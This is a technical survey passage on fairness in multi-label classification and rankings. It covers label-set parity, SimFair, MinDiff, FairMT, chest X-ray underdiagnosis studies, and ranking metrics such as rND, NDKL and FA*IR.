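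Zhang and colleagues developed a similar training method that uses a weighted loss instead of relabelling. They prove that it approaches the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness as the data grow and the optimisation improves. In their experiments, it outperformed competing methods more clearly than their post-processing method did. They also combined the two methods, training for fairness first and then adjusting the outputs, and tested this on the examination and census data using equalized odds. The combination mostly performed between the two methods used alone.

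## Several labels at once: what has to be equal

With L labels, a multi-label system gives each person a list of yes-or-no answers, Ŷ = (Ŷ₁, …, Ŷ_L), where Ŷᵢ = 1 means the person gets label i. An auditor can apply any of the binary criteria to each label separately. But the whole combination affects each person, and two groups can have equal rates for every label while receiving very different combinations.

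### Rates, numbers and label sets

Demographic parity could require any of the following to be the same in every group:

- The rate of each label: P(Ŷᵢ = 1 | A = a), for each label i.
- The number of labels per person: the shares of people who get no labels, one label, two labels and so on.
- The distribution of label sets: P(Ŷ = s | A = a), for each possible combination s.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study for the card company Mastercard, defines demographic parity for each label separately, while Liu and colleagues define it for the whole list of labels.

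Suppose two groups apply for an office job and a warehouse job, with these results.

| Offers received | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 50% | 0% |
| Office job only | 0% | 50% |
| Warehouse job only | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |

Half of each group gets an offer for each of the two jobs, so the offer rates are equal. The average number of offers is also equal, at one per person, because a group's average is the sum of its rates. Yet half of group 1 has both offers and the other half has none, while everyone in group 2 has exactly one.

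Equal numbers of offers are not enough either. If everyone in group 1 were offered only the office job and everyone in group 2 only the warehouse job, each person would have one offer, but the groups would never be offered the same job.

If each label set is equally common in both groups, the groups also have the same rate for each label and the same distribution of the number of labels per person. The reverse is true with two labels, but not always with three. Suppose the labels are a job, a nursery place and a training course. Half of group 1 gets the job and the nursery place, and the other half gets only the course. Half of group 2 gets the job and the course, and the other half gets only the nursery place. Every rate is 50%, and in each group half the people have two labels and half have one. But nobody in group 2 gets both the job and a nursery place, and a parent may be unable to work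 without one.

### Who counts as deserving

Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is favourable, so with several labels an auditor has to decide whom to compare. The label-by-label version requires that, among everyone qualified for the office job, each group has the same chance of being offered it. Liu and colleagues instead choose one favourable label set, such as "qualified for both jobs". Among people with exactly this true label set, the whole predicted label set must have the same distribution in every group.

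If everyone in the job example qualifies for both jobs, the label-by-label version holds, because each job is offered to half of the qualified people in each group. The version for label sets fails, because half of group 1 is offered both jobs, while nobody in group 2 is.

The two versions also compare different people. Suppose 100 people in each group qualify for the office job. Of these, 80 in group 1 and 20 in group 2 also qualify for the warehouse job. In both groups, the employer offers the office job to 75% of the people who qualify for both jobs and to 50% of those who qualify only for the office job. So 70% of the qualified people in group 1 get an office offer, compared with 55% in group 2. The label-by-label check finds this gap of 15 points, although people with the same qualifications have the same chance in both groups. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether qualifying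 for warehouse work is a good reason to prefer someone for an office job, and a comparison within label sets assumes that it is.

The version for label sets has its own serious weakness, because it protects only people with the chosen set. In group 2, the employer could refuse all 80 people who qualify only for the office job without violating it. An auditor could close this gap by repeating the comparison for every true label set, if each set had enough people.

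### Too few people in most label sets

L labels can form up to 2^L label sets, and real records are spread unevenly across them. Liu and colleagues turned the Adult census data into a multi-label task by predicting type of employer and occupation as well as income. The 48,842 records contain 152 label sets, but in the 30% of records kept for testing, only 18 sets had more than 100 people. If 100 people are split evenly between two groups and both true rates are 50%, the groups' observed rates will differ by ten points or more about a third of the time by chance alone.

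Small samples also make a system look less fair than it is. Liu and colleagues took the label set shared by the most people, for which they could measure the violation of equal opportunity reliably, and discarded some of those people at random. The measured violation was 0.17 both with everyone included and with a tenth of them, but it rose to 0.27 with a twentieth. These are averages over ten repetitions, so a single unlucky draw probably doesn't explain the rise. The violation is the size of a gap, which cannot be negative, so random errors in either direction tend to increase it. To compensate, Liu and colleagues also count people with similar label sets, at a lower weight.

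Finer groups leave even fewer people in each combination of label set and group. The Alan Turing Institute used nine labels, which allow 512 label sets, and 24 groups defined by gender, ethnicity and age together. This gives 12,288 combinations. A million customers spread evenly would put only about 81 in each, and the labels in these data are far from evenly spread.

An auditor can test for a weaker condition than full parity of label sets. Nine labels form only 36 pairs, so it is feasible to compare how often each group gets both labels of a pair. In the job example, this comparison would reveal the difference, as would comparing the share of each group that gets no label.

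### Why equal average scores are not enough

Liu and colleagues propose a condition that avoids counting label sets. Their models estimate a probability for each label and then assign every label whose probability is at least 0.5. According to their Proposition 3.1, demographic parity holds if the average predicted probability of each label is the same in every group. Equal opportunity holds if these averages are the same across groups among people with the favourable label set.

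Even for a single label, equal average predicted probabilities don't guarantee that two groups get the label at equal rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of the other group has 0.9 and half has 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, but the system gives the label to everyone in the first group and only half of the second. Equal averages aren't necessary for equal rates either. If everyone in one group has 0.6 and everyone in the other has 0.9, the averages differ but everyone gets the label.

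For people with features x, let p(ŷ | x) be the chance of each possible prediction and g(x) the list of estimated probabilities. The proof correctly writes a group's distribution of predictions as the average of p(ŷ | x) over its members, but then mistakenly replaces p(ŷ | x) with g(x). For one label, this replacement is valid if the system assigns labels at random, so that 60% of the people with a probability of 0.6 get the label, but a system with a cut-off at 0.5 gives the label to all of them.

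With several labels, random assignment would not fix the proof, because g(x) contains one probability per label, not one per label set. In the job example, suppose the estimated probabilities are all 0 or 1 and match the offers in the table. Each job then has an average probability of 0.5 in both groups, and a cut-off and random assignment both produce the offers shown. Equal averages therefore guarantee equal rates for each label only under random assignment, and they do not guarantee equal rates for each label set under either method.

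The violations that Liu and colleagues report, including the 0.17 above, are also differences in average probability, so they describe the model's scores. To assess its decisions, an auditor has to count the labels it assigns.

### Labels of unclear or unequal value

Many labels, unlike a job offer, are not clearly good for the person who receives them. Mastercard's models predict whether a cardholder will soon spend money in an industry for the first time, and banks use such predictions to target offers. A positive prediction may bring a customer a useful discount or an irrelevant advertisement. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes between withholding offers from a group and giving it poorly suited offers. Checking demographic parity can reveal unequal access to offers, but detecting poorly suited offers requires comparing error rates across groups.

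When neither receiving a label nor not receiving it is the favourable outcome, there is no favourable label set, and the number of labels is a poor measure of how well someone is treated. For example, a patient with three diagnoses is not better off than a patient with one. It still makes sense to compare rates and label sets between groups, and to apply equalized odds to each label.

Some labels, such as fraud alerts, are unwanted. For these, Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, suggest looking at the chance that a person gets none. The difference between two groups is the same size whether an auditor counts people with no alerts or people with at least one, but the ratio changes. If 95% of one group and 90% of another get at least one alert, the ratio is about 0.95. The shares without any alert are 5% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5. The choice therefore affects ratio tests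 such as the 80% rule.

Labels can also differ in importance, and the group at an advantage can differ from label to label. The Alan Turing Institute found both in its synthetic data, which imitated real spending patterns. These differences make the gaps between groups hard to combine into one score. If a group is ten points ahead on one label and ten points behind on another, the average gap is zero. Averaging the sizes of the gaps gives ten points but doesn't show which group is ahead on each label.

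Weights can express importance, but the institute's proposed formula does not work as intended. It multiplies the difference between one group's values of a fairness measure on two labels by the difference between the labels' weights. If the two labels have equal weights, the result is zero however far apart the values are. A weighted average of the gaps between groups would avoid this. The institute mentions weighted averages, medians and rankings by stakeholders as possible ways to reach a single score, and leaves the choice open.

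### Fair decisions that are unfair together

The value of one label can also depend on the others. For someone out of work, a first job offer usually matters far more than a second. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and two candidates get no offer. If each company rejects a different pair, the error rates are the same but everyone gets an offer.

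Separate decision-makers thus produce a label set together, even if none of them uses a multi-label system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "systemic failure" for when every decision goes against a person, and compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. Toups and colleagues made this comparison for three commercial speech recognition systems. On one set of 2,000 recordings, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

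Joint outcomes can also differ between groups in ways that separate error rates do not show. Earlier research had found that both dermatologists and image models do worse on darker skin. Toups and colleagues found that the models were also more likely to be all right or all wrong on the same image when it showed darker skin, whereas the dermatologists agreed to a similar extent across skin tones.

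*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening disadvantaged their group by US legal standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Checking selection rates separately for each position, or for each tool as New York's rules do, cannot identify people rejected from every position they applied to.

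Dwork and Ilvento showed that decisions that each satisfy a group fairness criterion can violate it when combined. In their example, two groups of equally qualified applicants apply to two colleges. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance at each college. In the second group, half the people are certain to get into each college and half have a 50% chance at each. Each college therefore accepts 75% of both groups. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.25², or 93.75%, in the first group. In the second group it is the average of 100% and 75%, or 87.5%.

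The reason is a simple identity:

P(at least one) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both)

If each college accepts the same share of both groups, the groups have equal chances of at least one acceptance only if they also have equal chances of two. In the mixed group, 62.5% get into both colleges, compared with 56.25% in the uniform group. The job example is the extreme case, where the corresponding shares are 50% and 0%.

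Dwork and Ilvento do not consider every such gap unfair. In the mixed group, the second application narrows the difference between stronger and weaker applicants' chances from 50 points to 25, and no two applicants' chances move further apart. The colleges could remove the gap between the groups by giving the same chance to all applicants at the same broad level of qualification, but they would then have to ignore real differences within that level.

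### When one label excludes another

Each person can usually accept only one job offer. Suppose each group in the job example has 100 people. The 50 people in group 1 with two offers will turn down 50 jobs, and the employers may then offer these to the other 50 people in that group. The gap between the groups could therefore disappear once the jobs are filled. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a similar objection to the worry about shared algorithms. If each firm hires one person and each firm's algorithm has a different favourite, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job. The paper argues that, without evidence, nobody should expect a variety of algorithms to lower unemployment substantially. This objection is about how many people find work, and doesn't address which groups they come from.

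In other cases, competition creates unfairness. Dwork and Ilvento consider a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a recruiter bids to show a job advertisement to 80% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men. A seller of household goods bids for everyone interested in its products, including half of the qualified women and a fifth of the qualified men, and always outbids the recruiter. Each advertiser treats women and men equally by its own standard. But if interest in household goods is unrelated to the recruiter's bids, the job advertisement reaches only 40% of the qualified women, compared with 64% of the men. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, under broad conditions, there are pairs of classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when they compete.

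They also propose a remedy called RandomizeThenClassify. The website first draws one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then considers only that advertiser's bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be drawn, the job advertisement reaches 40% of both qualified women and qualified men. However, more space stays empty. The share of these women who see no advertisement rises from 10% to 35%, and the share of men from 16% to 50%.

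Suppose the recruiter instead raises its bids for women, but the seller bids highest for new mothers. The recruiter then wins more space in front of other women, and may reach equal shares of women and men while new mothers still rarely see the job. A check by sex would not detect this, and recruiters often have no data on who is a parent.

### Fairness between labels

In some research on multi-label classification, "fairness" instead means predicting rare labels as accurately as common ones. *FairPO* (Mondal, Varmora and colleagues, 2025) divides labels into a "privileged" set, for which predictions should improve, and the rest, for which they should not get much worse. In the experiments, the privileged labels were the rarest 20%. On a collection of photographs with 80 types of object, the best version raised average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks correct cases above incorrect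 ones, from 86.3% to 89.8% for the rare labels. For the common labels, it fell from 90.7% to 90.3%. The experiments did not compare groups of people.

Tang (2026), in *Who gets the information?*, applies a similar idea to choosing a model's input variables. The method treats each label as if it were a person receiving a share of the available information, and a parameter α sets how to divide it. At α = 0 the method maximises the total information over all labels, and as α grows it gives more priority to the label with the least information. Tang states that this differs from the usual aim of avoiding dependence on a sensitive attribute.

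A system can perform equally well on every label and still perform worse for one group of people. Suppose a medical system detects a rare disease and a common one, each in 80% of the patients who have it. If half the patients with each disease are women, the system could be detecting both diseases in every affected man but only 60% of affected women. Equality between labels and equality between groups overlap as aims when a rare label applies mostly to one group, such as a disease that mainly affects women. Better detection of that disease helps women as a group, though the system may still miss it more often in women than in the few men who have it.

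## Training and checking fair multi-label classifiers

Most label sets occur too rarely to compare groups reliably, so Liu and colleagues' method, SimFair, also counts people whose true label sets are similar to the favourable one.

### How SimFair uses similar label sets

SimFair measures the resemblance by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Each person then counts towards the favourable group with the weight

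exp(γ(J − 1))

where J is the similarity between the person's true label set and the favourable one, and the designer chooses γ.

Suppose the favourable set is "qualified for the office job and the warehouse job". Someone who qualifies only for the office job has one of these two labels, so J = 0.5. This person's weight is 0.61 if γ is 1, 0.08 if γ is 5 and 0.007 if γ is 10. Someone whose labels exactly match the favourable set always has a weight of 1. At γ = 0, everyone has a weight of 1, so SimFair compares all members of each group, as demographic parity does. At a very large γ, only exact matches count, as in equal opportunity.

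Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of records and compute the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the predicted labels are.
2. Give each person in the batch a weight.
3. Compute each group's weighted average predicted probability for every label. The violation is the distance between the two groups' lists of averages.
4. Add the violation, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the loss and adjust the model to reduce the total.

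The penalty thus acts on average probabilities, which, as explained earlier, do not determine how often each group receives a label.

Choosing γ involves a trade-off, because a large γ leaves few people to average over and a small one mixes in people with different qualifications. In the earlier example, each group had 100 people qualified for office work. Of these, 80 in the first group and 20 in the second were also qualified for warehouse work. In both groups, people with both qualifications had a 75% chance of an office offer and the others had a 50% chance. A model that predicts these chances has no gap among people with the favourable set. Yet SimFair measures a gap for the office job of 14 points at γ = 1, six points at γ = 5 and less than one point at γ = 10, because the first group has more people with both qualifications. Training the model to reduce this false gap could make it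 less fair to people with equal qualifications.

### How well SimFair worked

Liu and colleagues lacked suitable data, so they tested SimFair on two standard datasets after turning features into labels. One is the version of Adult described earlier. The other is Credit, which covers 30,000 credit card customers and has default and education level as its labels. Each person has only one main occupation and one level of education, so these tasks are more like several multi-class problems than a case where people can have any number of labels. Liu and colleagues also chose the "favourable" sets by size rather than desirability, so the experiments test whether the method can close a gap but not whether closing it would help anyone.

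In the first experiment, described earlier, the direct estimate of the gap in Adult between people aged 25 to 44 and everyone else rose from 0.17 to 0.27 when only 5% of the favourable group was left. With the same 5%, SimFair gave 0.15 at γ = 5 and 0.23 at γ = 10, both closer to the original value. With 10% left, however, the direct estimate was still 0.17, while SimFair gave 0.14 at γ = 5. Borrowing from similar label sets therefore helped only when the favourable group was very small.

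The models in the second experiment were trained with different penalties. The table lists the remaining equal opportunity gaps, averaged over ten runs. The Credit results compare women with men.

| Favourable label set | No penalty | Demographic parity penalty | Direct equal opportunity penalty | SimFair, γ = 5 | SimFair, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, largest | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
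| Adult, 18th-largest | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Credit, 9th-largest | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.197 |

For the largest label set in Adult, the direct penalty worked about as well as SimFair. For the 18th-largest, SimFair reduced the gap by more than two thirds and the direct penalty by less than a third. The direct penalty had no effect on Credit's small group, probably because most training batches contained hardly anyone from it. SimFair did only slightly better there than a plain demographic parity penalty. The Credit figures are uncertain, since the test data may contain as few as ten people with this label set.

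Stronger penalties reduced accuracy much more on a measure that counts every label equally than on measures that give common labels more weight. This suggests that predictions of rare labels suffered most.

### Many labels and many groups

SimFair protects one favourable label set. A designer who wants each label to be fair to each group needs a penalty for every combination of label and group, which can make training too slow. Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*, faced this problem in a system that filters out content breaking a product's rules. Such a system can have between 10 and 1,000 rules, each with its own classifier, and removes an item if any classifier flags it. The favourable outcome is for content to stay up, so equal opportunity means that harmless content has the same chance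 of wrongful removal in every group.

They started from MinDiff, which penalizes a model if its scores for harmless items are distributed differently between two groups. Few items have a recorded group, so an ordinary training batch may contain hardly any. For each label, MinDiff therefore adds a separate set of harmless items from each group to every batch. With 100 labels and two groups, each batch needs 200 of these sets.

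Atwood and colleagues keep the amount of added data constant with two techniques:

- Task-overconditioning uses a single supply of items that break no rule at all. These items are harmless by every rule, so the penalties for all labels can share them.
- Group-interleaving adds items for only one group to each batch. The method draws this group at random, so every group gets its turn over many batches.

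Task-overconditioning also brings training closer to the real aim, because an item is wrongly removed only if it breaks no rule. But equal error rates for every label don't guarantee equal removal rates, just as equal acceptance rates at two colleges did not guarantee equal chances of at least one acceptance. Atwood and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if no two classifiers flag the same item, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a comment can be both toxic and insulting.

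In the real system, MinDiff was too slow to run. Training ran at 60% of the uncorrected model's speed with task-overconditioning alone and at 86% with both techniques. Using both techniques lowered the classifiers' average quality by 4%. The ratio of a minority group's wrongful removal rate to the baseline rate fell to 65% of its original value for one group and 83% for the other. Atwood and colleagues did not publish the original ratios, so readers cannot tell how much unfairness remained.

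MinDiff was fast enough to run on a public collection of online comments, and the faster version achieved a similar balance of accuracy and fairness there. Both did better than a single classifier trained to predict and equalize the final decision directly.

The method leaves few items for the shared supply if most items break some rule. It also ignores combined groups, such as Black women, because very few items in the data had more than one recorded group.

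### Models with several kinds of output

Some models answer yes-or-no questions, choose among several classes and estimate amounts, all from the same input. In *FairMT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train such models fairly even if each training example has labels for only some of the tasks. For yes-or-no tasks, they measure how far each group's true and false positive rates fall short of the best group's. For multi-class tasks, they do this for each class against the rest, which can miss differences in the kinds of error, as the triage example showed. For amounts, they compare the groups' average errors.

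FairMT then concentrates the penalty on the least fair tasks. A task with violation score ψ gets weight max(0, ψ/μ − τ), where μ sets how strongly to favour the worst tasks and τ makes the weights add up to one. With scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 and μ = 0.05, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The fairest task gets no correction, whereas an average would apply the penalty to all three.

Hu and colleagues describe the penalty as one-sided, meaning that it improves the groups that lag behind without making the best group worse. This holds only if each training step treats the best group's rate as a fixed target. For true positive rates, the penalty is the squared gap between the best and worst groups, so training could otherwise reduce it by making the best group worse.

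In the experiments, gaps between groups fell sharply with little or no loss of overall accuracy. On celebrity photographs with 29 yes-or-no labels, the equal opportunity gap between women and men was 3.9 points, compared with 22.3 for a standard multi-task method, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.1% compared with 87.7%. On online comments, the equalized odds gap between racial groups fell from 22.9 to 10.1 points on the yes-or-no tasks. These measures all cover one task at a time, so they do not show whether groups receive different combinations of outputs.

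### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Diagnosing disease from chest X-rays is a multi-label task because one image can show several diseases, and large public collections of labelled images have made it one of the best-studied. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict 14 labels and compared true positive rates between groups for each label. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups averaged 22.6 percentage points across the labels and reached 44 points for pneumonia. Gaps by insurance type averaged 10 points. Across the study's image collections, average gaps by sex ranged from 4.5 to 19 points.

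The groups at a disadvantage varied by disease. Hispanic patients had a true positive rate below the median of the racial groups for nine of 13 diseases, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were below the median of the insurance groups for ten. Chance may explain part of the largest racial gaps. Native Americans made up 0.29% of the patients and the test set contained a tenth of the data, so it would have included only about 20 of them.

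The best-known result concerns patients whom a model wrongly classifies as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined the label "no finding", which applies when an image has none of the disease labels. In the Boston data, models wrongly gave this label more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, and more often to Hispanic women than to white women. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the result for people over 80 rests on very few images.

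"No finding" corresponds to the empty label set, so this study comes closer to a joint test than the earlier one. But it doesn't cover cases where a patient has several diseases and the model finds only some of them.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the test images came from the same sources as the training images and share their biases. If doctors missed a disease more often in one group, the data wrongly record the missed cases as healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake appears correct. The true gaps could therefore be larger than the measured ones, and an unfair model could show no gap.

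Later studies confirm that results for one label do not carry over to others. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, Glocker and colleagues found that women were at a disadvantage on "no finding" and Black patients on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a newer kind of model, trained on images and text, wrongly declared patients healthy at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

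The most thorough follow-up, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), separates two possible causes of such gaps. A model may be worse at telling sick from healthy patients in one group, or it may do this equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall, so that a shared threshold produces different error rates. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models, each for a single finding. Within each of two hospitals, no model showed a statistically significant racial difference in how well it ranked sick above healthy patients. But false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital and six at the second.

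Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of white patients', but they also found only 50% of the diseases in Hispanic patients' images, compared with 70% in white patients'. This fits the earlier finding that models wrongly label Hispanic patients as healthy more often. However, no overall racial difference in missed findings was statistically significant at either hospital. Most gaps by insurance were no longer significant once Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age.

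A hospital could respond by setting a separate threshold for each group, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned in 2021 that such thresholds are unreliable for small groups, and that their number grows quickly when a hospital combines sex, age and race. Having several labels multiplies that number further, so a hospital with 14 labels and 24 combined groups would need 336 thresholds.

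Thresholds also determine which patients' rare findings a model misses. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, lowered the thresholds for rare findings to help the worst-served groups, without changing the model's scores. On a small dataset, the share of rare findings that the model missed fell from 47% to 27%. But the number of rare labels it assigned rose from about five to 39 per 100 images, so doctors would have far more false alarms to check. On the Boston images, the share missed fell only from 87% to 74%, and the model still missed 88% of rare findings in the worst-served racial group.

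Recent studies mostly test labels one at a time. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares groups on eight labels separately, and *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) treats four labels as separate yes-or-no tasks. Such tests cannot show whether a model misses several diseases in the same patient more often in one group, leaving more patients in that group with no diagnosis at all.

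### What a sound check reports

An auditor should report each group's true and false positive rates for every label, along with the thresholds used. If lower thresholds reduce missed cases, the auditor should also report how many extra alerts they cause.

For whole label sets, the auditor can compare how often each group gets an entirely correct set and how often people who should have at least one label get none. With X-rays, the rate of missing labels is the share of sick patients to whom the model assigns no disease label. Gaps between groups for a particular label set or pair of labels are worth reporting if enough people have that combination.

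Each error rate should be reported with the number of people it is based on. In the small dataset used by Pham and colleagues, each rare finding occurred in three to 19 test images. If two groups each have ten patients with a disease and a model's true miss rate is 30% in both, the observed miss rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance in 46% of samples. Missing group data can also distort comparisons. Pham and colleagues report that the model missed 27% of rare findings overall but only 16% in the worse-served sex, which is possible because only 49% of the test images had usable information on sex.

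The uncertainty has to reflect the number of patients rather than images, because several images of one patient tend to produce the same error. When Lotfinia and colleagues assigned patients' races at random, so that any racial gap was due to chance, a test that counted images found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, while a test that resampled whole patients did so 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The auditor also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Checking 14 labels for gaps by sex, age, race and insurance takes 56 tests, and about three would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the model were perfectly fair. When a gap is not significant, the auditor should state the smallest gap the test could have detected.

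## Group representation near the top of a ranking

The criteria for classification compare how often groups receive an output, such as a loan or a set of labels. In a ranking, everyone receives a position, and no position is simply favourable or unfavourable. As Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) point out in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, a place in the top five is at least as good as one in the top ten, which is at least as good as one in the top 20. Moving one person up also moves someone else down, and position bias makes these changes matter more near the top.

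### A fair share of every top k

Counting the top k people as selected turns a ranking into a yes-or-no decision. Demographic parity then holds exactly when each group's share of the top k equals its share of the whole pool. But checking only one k can miss a gap higher up the list, as New York's median rule can. The closest analogue of demographic parity for a whole ranking therefore requires these shares to be equal at every k.

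Exact equality is impossible for most k. For example, the person in first place belongs to only one group. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the rule adopted by the job network LinkedIn, which allows for rounding. If p is a group's target share, the top k should contain at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. With a target of 30%, the top five should contain one or two members of the group.

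Yang and Stoyanovich illustrate different degrees of unfairness with three lists of five women (F) and five men (M).

| List | Order |
|---|---|
| Separated | M M M M M F F F F F |
| Mixed | M M F M M F M F F F |
| Alternating | M F M F M F M F M F |

With a target of 50%, only the alternating list satisfies the rounding rule. The mixed list has too few women at k = 2 and at every k from 4 to 8.

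### Scoring the whole list

A pass or fail gives no sense of degree, so Yang and Stoyanovich proposed three scores. The simplest, the normalized discounted difference (rND), is

rND = (1/Z) × Σ |sᵢ − p| / log₂ i, for i = 10, 20, 30 and so on

Here sᵢ is the protected group's share of the top i, and p is its share of the whole list. The logarithm gives early cut-offs more weight. Z is the largest value the sum can take for a list of that length and group size, so 0 is the fairest score and 1 the least fair.

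The second score, rKL, replaces the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It sums s × ln(s/p) over all groups, where s is a group's share of the top i and p its share of the whole list, so it also works for more than two groups. The third, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other people in the top i with the same ratio in the whole list. It sets the ratio to zero when the top i contains no one outside the protected group, so if women are the protected group, a top ten of only women counts the same as one with no women. Yang and Stoyanovich recommend rRD only when the protected group is a minority.

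Geyik and colleagues use a variant called normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). It computes the divergence at every position i, weights each value by 1/log₂(i + 1) and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

The original rND cannot distinguish between different orders of a list of ten, because its only cut-off is the end of the list, where the share of women is the same in every order. The calculation below therefore uses every position and NDKL's weights for both scores on the mixed list.

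| Position | Person | Women's share so far | Weight | Weighted difference | Weighted divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 0% | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | M | 0% | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.437 |
| 3 | F | 33% | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| 4 | M | 25% | 0.43 | 0.108 | 0.056 |
| 5 | M | 20% | 0.39 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| 6 | F | 33% | 0.36 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| 7 | M | 29% | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 8 | F | 38% | 0.32 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
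| 9 | F | 44% | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 10 | F | 50% | 0.29 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | 4.54 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

rND divides a list's total difference by the largest possible total, which is the separated list's 1.72, so the mixed list's rND is 1.31/1.72, or 0.76. The mixed list's NDKL is 1.35/4.54, or 0.30. NDKL does not divide by the worst case, so even the separated list scores only 0.48.

### How cut-offs and discounts change the verdict

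The rND of the same three lists depends heavily on where the cut-offs lie.

| List | Every position | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 6, 9 | 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Alternating | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The alternating list is perfectly fair if the cut-offs fall on even positions, but it scores 0.39 if every position is a cut-off. Most of that score comes from the first position, where the share of women can only be 0% or 100%. With cut-offs at 5 and 10, any list with two women in its top five scores 0.20, even if the first three people are all men.

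The discount can change which of two rankings looks fairer. With cut-offs at every position and the usual discount, the order M M F F M F M F M F scores 0.57 and the order M F M M F M M F F F scores 0.53, so the second looks fairer, since lower scores are fairer. If all positions have equal weight, the scores are 0.43 and 0.49, and the first looks fairer.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked the defendants in the COMPAS data and compared Black defendants with the rest. Ranking by predicted risk of reoffending gave an rND of 0.44 and an rKL of 0.17, while ranking by number of prior arrests gave an rND of 0.23 and an rKL of 0.04. For small gaps, rKL grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts rKL to about a quarter. A ranking can therefore have an rKL near zero despite a gap that is clear from its rND.

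### Properties that the scores lack

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked 11 measures against 13 desirable properties. Of these properties, rND, rKL and rRD have only one, which is that their values stay within fixed limits. Among those they lack are the following:

- The score should show which group is at a disadvantage. A list with all five women first has the same rND as one with all five men first. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in NDKL, which Schumacher and colleagues did not test.
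- Moving a protected person above an equally relevant person from the other group should always count in the protected group's favour. With rND, the move makes the score worse if the protected group already has more than its share.
- A swap near the top should change the score more than a swap further down. With cut-offs at every tenth position, swapping first and second place changes nothing.
- The worst possible scores should not depend on the length of the list or the size of the groups.

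The last failure is particularly serious for small minorities. In a list of 100 people that includes ten women, rND with the original cut-offs is 1 if all the women come first but only 0.36 if they all come last. Women's share of the top ten can exceed their share of the list by 90 percentage points but fall short of it by only ten, so even their complete exclusion from the top scores as fairly mild unfairness.

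Schumacher and colleagues do not expect any measure to have every property. But an auditor who uses one of these scores should at least report each group's share of the top k for several values of k, to show the direction of the gap.

### FA\*IR: allowing for chance

A fair process can produce an uneven list by chance. FA\*IR, a method that Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, therefore tests whether a group's representation is too low to be plausible as chance. It treats each place as a coin toss that comes up "protected" with probability p, so the number of protected people in the top k follows a binomial distribution. The top k fails the test if the probability of a number at or below the observed one is at most the significance level α.

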